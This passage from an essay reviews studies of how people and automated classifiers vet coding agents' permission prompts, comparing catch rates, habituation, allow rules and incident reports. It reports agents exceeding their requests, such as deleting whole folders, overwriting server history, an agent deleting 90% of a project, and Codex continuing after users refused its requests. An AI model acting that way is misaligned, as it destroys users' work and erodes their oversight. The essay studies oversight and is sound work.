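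Nguyen and colleagues also tried misleading names taken from unrelated programs. These lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, probably because students had to trace the code to answer the question. People can respond to an approval prompt without tracing any code, so a misleading script name such as `check-deps.py` may do more harm there.

### Finding a flaw without being told to look

The students in these experiments all had a specific question to answer, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems without knowing whether there are any. Experiments on code review, in which one developer checks another's changes before the team adopts them, are closer to the reviewer's task.

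Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 participants, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays, without mentioning security. For 80 participants, the code contained a well-known flaw called SQL injection. It inserted a user's text directly into a database query, so the user could change what the query did. Fifty-two of them (65%) found it. For the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking it, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. Only 14 (21%) found this flaw, although it is just as easy to fix and all the code needed to find it was on the screen.

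The researchers then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let them look again. Of the 28 who had missed the textbook flaw, 13 now found it. Many explained that they had needed a reminder to think about security. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only 7 found it after the warning. Eight people who missed it said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found the flaw in the code they were shown.

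This suggests that reviewers will catch a notorious command, such as one that deletes the whole home folder, much more easily than an unfamiliar one that does equal damage. A test made up of notorious commands would therefore overstate how well people read commands.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, which compared different instructions. The researchers gave 150 developers 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file if the database reported an error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

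| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Look for security flaws, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Look for security flaws, with a 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Adding one sentence about security greatly improved detection. Without it, nearly everyone missed the logged password. The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even though both had items that pointed to the two flaws and the shorter one included only items relevant to the code. Some participants lacked the knowledge to answer the items. One saw which method the code used and judged it a good choice. A few others ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

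*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* also recommends a checklist of questions to ask before giving approval. These questions may work better than the checklists Braz and colleagues tested, because the user has to check facts such as which account a command will use, but the earlier results are a reason not to assume so.

It isn't clear which group in the table a user of a coding agent resembles. An approval prompt is a kind of security instruction, because it asks whether to allow something. But a developer waiting for a login test to pass is mostly wondering whether the command will help. Participants who missed the flaws similarly said they had been concentrating on the code's structure and readability. An instruction that appears with every command may also lose its effect, whereas the participants read theirs once.

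The detection rates in both experiments correspond to catch rates, but the experiments can't provide a false-block rate because every participant reviewed flawed code. Developers who look for security flaws may also raise more false alarms, which would interrupt the work of a coding agent's user.

### Which experience helps

In both of Braz and colleagues' experiments, years of professional experience made no significant difference to whether developers found the flaws. Developers who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code did better in the first experiment and were better at finding the logged password in the second. Those who often reviewed code also did better in the first experiment, but not significantly better in the second.

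The one person who found the logged password without a security instruction worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about logging passwords.

Familiarity with the particular language also matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that experience with Python or JavaScript mostly helped students with that language and carried over little to the other. So a technical user of a coding agent who has written Java for ten years but rarely used the shell may read a dense pipeline like a beginner.

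In Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues' experiments, more advanced students worked more efficiently, whether or not the code was obfuscated. An earlier session of similar tasks also helped students with clear code, but very little with obfuscated code. If the same is true of commands, approving hundreds of ordinary ones won't prepare people to read an encoded one.

### Willing readers with time to spare

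People in these experiments read under better conditions than most users of coding agents. They had volunteered, reading was their only task, and they could usually spend several minutes on a piece of code. Their results are best treated as an upper limit on how well those users read. If people miss half the flaws under these conditions, they will probably miss more when they read the same text in a hurry.

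The limit applies only to similar readers and similar text, so 46% and 61% may not be the highest possible catch rates for commands. A two-line command is much quicker to check than 160 lines of Java, and users know their own projects, whereas the participants were seeing the code for the first time. But the developers had all the code they needed on the screen, whereas `make clean` doesn't show the commands it will run.

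The samples also leave out people who lost patience. Of the 522 people who opened the second code-review experiment, 357 left before the end, and the researchers excluded another 15. Someone who is tired of approval prompts still has to answer them if the agent is to continue, and the quickest way to keep the work moving is to answer "yes".

Braz and colleagues found that developers who spent longer on the review were more likely to notice the logged password, and that those with longer interruptions were less likely to. But the interruptions in their experiment took developers away from the review, whereas an approval prompt interrupts the user's other work to ask for one. The user has to stop, judge a command and return to work, perhaps dozens of times a day. To measure how well people do this, researchers would have to give them a job to finish and mix a few harmful requests in with many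 harmless ones.

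## Experiments in which people approve or refuse agent actions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that came close to this design. Anthropic had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and given them coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

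### One dangerous command per session

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

For a share *p* measured in *n* sessions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives 2.1 percentage points for the testers and 1.9 for the classifier, so chance can't explain a gap of 75 points. But the formula treats every session as an independent trial, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% would be weak evidence of how the classifier handles others.

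Of the five conditions for vetting a command, the study mainly tests whether people notice a dangerous one. A developer who read a clearly dangerous command would probably have recognised the danger without knowing much about the project. However, it is unclear how well the testers knew the shell, because Anthropic's article describes them as professional testers, while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them paid developers.

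Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with habituation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue that built up during the session can't be the main reason for the low average. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of approving everything. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers at each stage, so we can't calculate a margin of error for either rate.

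The testers weren't working on their own projects or risking their own files, so they were probably less careful than they would normally be. Other features of the study may have raised the catch rate. People tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and a swapped-in command may have been unrelated to the work in progress, which would have made it easier to notice.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 13.6% of those too, they did no better than refusing at random. That seems unlikely, since Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of prompts in ordinary work. But the testers' 5% catch rate late in a session is not far above that 3%. The figures come from different people in different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

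Anthropic was also testing a change to its own product and published the results in its announcement of that change. The gap is so large that a somewhat different choice of commands probably wouldn't reverse it, but the exact percentages are less trustworthy until someone else repeats the study.

### Where the testers and the classifier disagreed

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The number of commands that both allowed, and the number that both rejected, can be found by subtraction.

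| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused 13.6% of these commands, or about 16. This suggests that the commands that were hard for the classifier were hard for people too. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

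Asking people about only the commands the classifier flags could be much worse than letting the classifier block them. If the testers had answered those prompts as they did in the study, they would have refused 137 of the 937 and approved the rest. A prompt that appeared rarely and carried a warning might get a more careful answer, but the study didn't test this.

The classifier's catch rate also depends on the test. It caught 83% of the 52 real dangerous actions in Anthropic's earlier set. It caught 93% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier, partly by using attacks from the same collection.

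In most of the earlier misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the agent overwrites the history on the server. The user knows whether they meant to allow that, but the testers in the August study had no such knowledge, because the projects weren't theirs and the dangerous command had been inserted.

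Anthropic had earlier called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. The August result is compatible with this because it compares the classifier with how 1,053 people reviewed actions, and few of them can have read every prompt carefully.

### A game with a 60-second clock

People did far better in a browser game that a developer published in 2026. Players have 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, which presents the game as a test of how well they can tell dangerous commands from benign ones under time pressure. The results, from over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, appear in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players made about ten decisions per run, or one every six seconds, including a pause of a couple of seconds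 after every mistake.

The mean catch rate was 66.3%, but it depended on the type of threat:

| Type of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as adding a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data to unknown servers or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project, such as reading stored cloud passwords | 35.0% |

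Players missed the less obvious threats about three times as often as the destructive ones. Braz and colleagues found a similar difference in code review, where reviewers spotted a well-known flaw much more easily than an obscure one. A command that prints a password file deletes nothing and is usually short. To see the danger, a reader has to know what the file contains and realise that the agent didn't need it.

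The game therefore tests decoding more than Anthropic's study does, and it also tests whether people use the context they have. Of its 37 threats, players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of them approved. Like `npm test`, this command runs a script from the project's settings file. The script analysed the project's files as expected but also sent data to an outside server. Its contents were visible in the log of the agent's earlier steps, just above the prompt.

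The game had three such commands with familiar script names. Players missed them 52.5% of the time (in 9,482 decisions), compared with 28.4% for other threats that sent data out or ran untrusted code. Unlike a reviewer who sees only `make clean`, these players could read the script, but they had six seconds per decision and many probably never looked at the log. Putting the relevant facts near the command may not be enough if people have to find them among other text.

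Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked 59% of requests to use a company's internal server for software packages, 45% of requests to delete a folder of old build output, and 43% of requests to stop a program that was occupying a network port. The write-up singles these out as commands that players often blocked, so the overall false-block rate must be lower, but it doesn't give that rate. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of runs, and in 20.8% of runs they did so while blocking at most one in five harmless commands. 7% of players approved everything.

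Some of the misses are debatable. For example, 45.9% of players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints the settings file of a widely used shell. Some developers keep passwords and keys in that file, and for them approval would be a mistake. But the game counts the command as a threat for everyone, so players whose own file holds no secrets also lost points for approving it.

Players improved over the first few commands and got worse towards the end of a run. The author sees signs of fatigue in the decline but also suggests that people hurried as time ran out. Hurrying seems more likely to me, because the decline came after less than a minute of play.

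The sample is large but self-selected. Many players came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Anyone who played more than once could have seen the same commands again.

### Why the catch rates are so far apart

The players' catch rate was nearly five times the testers'. The gap is even wider for similar commands. Players caught 88.3% of the obviously destructive commands, probably the closest match to Anthropic's clearly dangerous ones.

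The players knew to look for threats because that was their only task at every prompt in the game, while the testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. Braz and colleagues' experiments showed how much a single sentence about security can matter. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people deceived by compromised assistants, similarly argues that people who delegate a task think about whether it is done rather than whether it is safe.

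Threats were also much more common in the game, making up about 34% of the commands, while each tester saw one threat, sometimes after more than 50 ordinary prompts. This difference in frequency can change people's decisions even if they read every command equally well.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgements, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they act. Suppose that every command gives the reader an impression of danger, which we can put on a scale. Harmless commands average 0 and harmful ones 1.5, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The reader refuses a command if the impression is above a threshold *t*. The catch rate *c* and the false-block rate *f* are then

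*c* = 1 − Φ(*t* − 1.5)

*f* = 1 − Φ(*t*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. With a threshold of 1.08, the reader catches 66% of harmful commands and refuses 14% of harmless ones. With a threshold of 2.6, the same reader catches 14% and refuses 0.5%. The value of 1.5 is only an illustration, but it shows that a difference as large as the one between the two studies doesn't require any difference in skill.

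Raising the threshold makes sense when harm is rare, because mistaken refusals hold up the work. With the lower threshold, about 71% of the reader's refusals would be correct at a base rate of 34%, but fewer than 10% would be correct at a base rate of 2%.

Experiments in which people search images for rare objects show this kind of shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which making the target rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. People mostly became less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see one, and they usually raised fewer false alarms. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same pattern as beginners.

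Rarity probably explains only part of the gap between the game and Anthropic's study, though. The miss rate was 33.7% in the game and 86.4% in Anthropic's study, a larger difference than in the image searches. Caruso and colleagues also cite several experiments in which the effect of rarity appeared only when people found out whether their answers were right. The game gave players this feedback by pausing after each mistake, but Anthropic doesn't describe giving its testers any.

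Another possibility is that most testers didn't read the prompt. If they had read one prompt in five as well as the players did and approved the rest unread, their catch rate would have been about 13%, close to the one Anthropic found. Their false-block rate would have been nearly 3%, rather than the 0.5% in the illustration above. The missing false-block rate could therefore help show whether the testers read the commands and gave them the benefit of the doubt or approved them unread.

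The 60-second limit should have narrowed the gap, because reading is harder in a hurry. Anthropic's testers had no such limit, though they did have work to finish. The warning and the frequent threats evidently more than offset the effect of the time limit.

People who use coding agents at work are more like the testers, because nobody warns them before a particular command, harmful requests are rare, and they have a job to do. But they know their own projects and have more to lose, so their catch rate may be higher than 13.6%. The game's 66.3% is still a poor guide to how much they would catch in everyday work.

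### Approving actions described in plain language

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used approval prompts that people could understand without decoding commands. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Each prompt described an action in a short phrase, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and listed the data, recipient or amount involved. The prompts showed no shell text, and participants saw a tool's technical name only if they opened an extra panel.

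The day consisted of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the participants' tasks. The other seven went beyond the request (overreach), such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The study therefore mainly tests whether people compare an action with what they asked for. Participants could refuse an action with one click, and the day then continued.

Yan compared three arrangements. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model had already reviewed the actions, and participants decided only on those it hadn't allowed. In the third, participants wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or require the assistant to ask.

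| | Approval of every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Participants who decided about every action also completed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they wrongly blocked about 6%. They caught 60% of the actions that should have been blocked, a much higher rate, so they could clearly tell the two kinds apart. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

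The 60% is hard to compare with the catch rates for dangerous commands because overreach isn't always harmful. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight. In the first group, 30 of the 34 participants approved it, and many may have welcomed the help. Without that action, the group's catch rate would be 68%. But 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, although nobody had asked for either.

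Participants missed some overreach even with plain-language descriptions, although the conditions were otherwise favourable for catching it. More than a third of the actions were overreach, and participants had no other work to do. Before starting, they had also answered eight questions about what an assistant should do by itself, five of which described things the user hadn't requested. But the tasks weren't their own, and no real money or data was at risk. The experiment didn't test whether the same people would do better or worse with shell commands on the screen. Hossain and colleagues come closer to that question with an experiment that compares four approval displays.

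### When a cautious system hands the decision back

The model in Yan's second arrangement allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. Blocking all 10 would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Participants instead approved 46% of the overreach. They knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, but they were no stricter than people who had to approve everything.

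This test is small, with one fixed decision for each of 18 actions. Automated reviewers have more trouble when a request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Yan notes that automated review missed some of the actions that went beyond what the user had allowed.

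User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimates that the group that wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved or refused each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from automated review was smaller and not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the other participants, but the result was similar among those from the initial random assignment.

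The main reason was that the rules seldom settled whether an action could go ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people approved 133 when the assistant asked, and only 15 ran automatically. Even for access to private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never", although "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping any necessary action.

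It's less clear why this group approved so much. Fatigue probably isn't the reason, because this group saw fewer prompts than the group that approved every action. Participants who had forbidden a type of action were never asked about it, so those who were asked may have been more permissive, which could explain part of the difference. But it can't explain all of it, because the group as a whole let more overreach through even when we count the actions its rules blocked.

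People's earlier answers didn't reliably predict what they would approve either. In 56 cases, a participant in this group had said beforehand that an assistant should never take such an action, but later chose a rule that made it ask. They approved the action in 24 of these cases. Some may have changed their minds on seeing a specific, inexpensive or apparently useful action, and others may have approved without much thought. Yan's data can't separate the two. Participants felt in control under all three arrangements, and the group with the weakest protection didn't give reliably lower ratings.

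## Records of deployed agents, user reports and surveys

Vendors' records show how people respond to approval prompts in ordinary work, when they have their own files and deadlines and no researcher has inserted a dangerous command. The records seldom show whether people decided correctly.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the share of refusals had more than halved. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. People may have been paying less attention, or the agent may have been making fewer bad requests. Allow rules should have lowered the approval rate, since they mostly remove prompts for routine commands and leave a riskier mix.

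OpenAI's automatic reviewer gives a rough idea of how many requests people ought to refuse. Trębacz and colleagues ran it on a sample of requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI staff had approved. It accepted 99.1% of them, so it would have stopped about one in 110. Some of those it would have stopped were probably harmless, and it must also have let some harmful ones through. But if harmful requests are about as rare in Claude Code, their share is close to the 1% in the earlier example, where a careful and a careless reviewer both approved 97% of requests.

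Anthropic thinks many users approve permission requests by reflex. Its best evidence is that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts. So users are willing to reject what the agent proposes, and they evidently read at least some of what it shows them.

The gap doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, though. A plan covers a whole task and offers more to object to. Suppose that a plan has 16 steps and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one, independently of the others. The chance of rejecting the plan is then

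1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

Real plans aren't this tidy, but the calculation shows that the same level of attention could produce both figures. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a different approach, such as another software library, even when the user sees no danger in the plan.

### Rules that stop the prompt from appearing

The approval rate counts only the prompts that people see, and many users see fewer of them because they have created allow rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

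Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command that begins with `python`. Such a rule is nearly as broad, because Python can run any code it is given. For example, `python -c "print(2 + 2)"` runs the code between the quotation marks, and the rule would allow any other code in its place.

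It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, and almost half of all users have effectively stopped reviewing commands. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of all users have effectively stopped.

Other shortcuts are common. Sixty-two percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without any checks. These users worked at an AI company, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the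 main reason for the shortcuts.

The software influences how broad a rule becomes. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, describes how OpenCode, an open-source agent, handles "always allow". OpenCode has a list of about 130 entries that sets how many words of a command to keep in the rule. For `git` it keeps two, so a user who always allows `git commit` hasn't also allowed `git push`. Narrower rules protect users better but leave them more prompts to answer.

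### What changes with experience

People hand over more decisions as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Some of this may be self-selection, since people who dislike supervising an agent closely may also use it most. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so new users had to find the setting before they could change it.

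Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

Watching can't fully replace approval, because an interruption comes after the agent has started to act. Half of all turns also end within about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem. Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Some of these interruptions may have prevented damage, but most seem to have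 been about getting the work done.

A similar pattern appears in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected in another 45.7%, mostly by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. People who use coding agents therefore object to about half of what the agent delivers, but they do so once they can see the result.

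The same logs contain 2 million actions. More than 45% are shell commands, an average of about 50 per session. A few very long sessions probably raise this average, and many of the commands only read files, which most agents allow without asking. Still, someone who insisted on approving every command would often see as many prompts in one session as Anthropic's paid testers had seen when their catch rate fell to about 5%.

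Anthropic's published figures don't include how long users take to answer a prompt. Response times would be useful because an answer given within half a second can't follow a careful reading. The closest data come from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 42.4% in the tenth where they had the most, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

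This looks like habituation, but reviewers didn't respond any faster. The study measured the hours between when a change was submitted and when it was reviewed, and the change may have spent most of them waiting in a queue. Other explanations are that the agents' code may have improved, or that reviewers may have learned which changes were safe to approve.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred with and without manual approval. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code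 scored 10.

Anthropic found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how readily the monitoring flags each kind. The following invented figures show how this could mislead:

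| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unintended harm, all flagged | 24 | 24 |
| Flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Here the two modes are equally safe, but the monitoring raises more false alarms about auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. It doesn't give the number of sessions either, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

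The two groups may also have been doing different work. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and some people avoided it for their riskiest tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who normally uses auto mode but checks every action by hand when a session touches live systems. Harm of severity 7 is much more likely in such sessions, however well the person reviews the actions. If many users did the same, the comparison would make manual approval look worse than it is.

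Users in manually approved sessions also may not have read the harmful command. If Anthropic counted sessions in which a broad allow rule let the command through, part of the 6.3% reflects those rules rather than how well people read commands. Auto mode ignores such rules. The grading may also have counted some deliberate choices as unintended harm, because a user can knowingly approve an action they never asked for.

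Auto mode sessions, on the other hand, probably contain more actions, since the agent can run for longer without stopping, and each action is another chance to do damage. The gap per action could therefore be larger than the reported one. The comparison is consistent with the experiment on paid testers but is much weaker evidence, and the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 doesn't reliably measure how much safer auto mode is.

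### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Public complaints give more detail about what went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports about agents and files from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from GitHub, where users report faults in software. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses that hadn't been shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its work.

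Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without conveying what it would do to the user's files. These add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both problems. A clearer display can't help users who have turned prompts off.

The approval prompt can also fail when it appears and the command is easy to read. In one report, a user was programming with Claude, which repeatedly used `rm -rf` to delete configuration files. Many developers would recognise the danger of that command at a glance, but the user approved it each time without reading the prompt, so a better explanation of the command would not have helped.

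In another report, a user asked Copilot to move a file, and Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder. The approval prompt worked as intended, giving the user a chance to stop the deletion. Such cases are probably heavily underreported, since people have little reason to complain about a deletion that never happened. We therefore can't use these reports to estimate what share of harmful commands users catch.

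In some reports, the user couldn't check the full command because the software didn't show all of it. One Codex user complained that the prompt displayed only the part before the first `&&`. In the earlier `git` example, that user would have seen only `cd shop` and approved the rest without seeing it. In another report, Codex displayed a different command from the one it ran on Windows, because the software had wrapped the command in a second shell. A Claude Code user reported that the approval window scrolled past the agent's reasoning before they could read it.

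Faulty or excessive prompts also encourage people to give up on them. Some users reported 20 to 30 prompts per task, and others found that "don't ask again" had no effect. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Where a report of such a mistake made the outcome clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but 40% of the losses were permanent in whole or in part. The researchers' remedy is a file system that holds changes back until the user has reviewed them.

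### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked developers directly. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, interviewed 18 people who used coding agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could describe their habits with more than one answer:

| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 respondents |
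|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Fewer than half of the participants said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, who sometimes turned the prompts off, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

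People also said they save their attention for risky requests, with 76.6% looking more closely when the agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to deal with dozens of prompts, and it would work well for commands that look dangerous, but less well for one like `make clean`, which looks routine and may delete the wrong folder.

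Of the 115 respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how agents behave in general, but 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. The two groups add up to 156, so at least 41 people gave both answers. The answers are compatible, because a developer can understand how an agent works and distrust its account of itself for that very reason. This is an argument for showing the literal command as well as the agent's description.

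However, the first answer probably reflects some overconfidence. In interviews, where people could explain themselves at length, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood only the output and what they could observe. Another had approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what they expected.

Refusing a request didn't always give people control either. The same interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. A refusal recorded in a vendor's log may therefore have only delayed the action the user wanted to prevent.

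### Self-reports and usage records

Careful readers could also produce a 97% approval rate, so the usage records don't show that the survey's 47.7% is wishful thinking. The records and the survey also cover different people. Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through their professional contacts, social media and online forums, and people with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to take part.

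Both sources suggest that a sizable minority of users still wants to decide case by case. In the survey, 22.4% said they refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. In Anthropic's records, 38% of users had never switched off the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Of the respondents, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights. A rule that allows every `python` command undermines the first limit, because a Python program can normally read any file the user can, including one with passwords in it. Broad rules are common in Claude Code, so some developers' settings probably allow actions that they would refuse if the agent asked for permission.

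The paid testers' results are harder to reconcile with the survey. They refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while three quarters of the survey's respondents say they look closely at requests to write or delete. The testers may have been less careful because the projects weren't their own, but the user who repeatedly approved `rm -rf` was working on their own files. To settle the question, researchers would have to survey people and log their decisions on the same prompts.

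### Defaults that no longer ask about each command

Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code as an option in March and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August. Large organisations still had to switch it on at first, so that their administrators could review the change. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans.

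OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April. It decides, in place of a person, whether an action may leave the sandbox. Of the 720 such actions in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, Auto-review denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so three decisions reached a person. By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most use of Codex's desktop version inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed.

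OpenCode has no automatic reviewer. According to *Harness Engineering*, its default setting allows any action inside the project folder. It asks the user before the agent touches other folders or reads `.env` files (which often contain passwords), and when the agent gets stuck in a loop. A second version of its permission system instead denies whatever the user hasn't allowed, so not every change leads to fewer questions.

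These changes reduce the number of prompts. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Future approval rates won't be comparable with the 97% rate, because the remaining prompts will come from a different mix of people and tasks.

Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes themselves, and OpenAI says higher-risk actions should stop for review, although Auto-review can now do much of that reviewing. Some customers use other criteria to decide which actions to approve themselves. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but approves each action himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

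This advice from vendors assumes that people who choose to check a few important commands will read them better than the average user reads dozens of routine ones. That is plausible, since they see fewer prompts and know why they are looking. But neither Anthropic's approval rate nor its comparison of flagged sessions separates these people from other users, so neither shows how well they read commands. Their choice of risky work may even have made manual approval look worse.

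## Commands pasted from web pages

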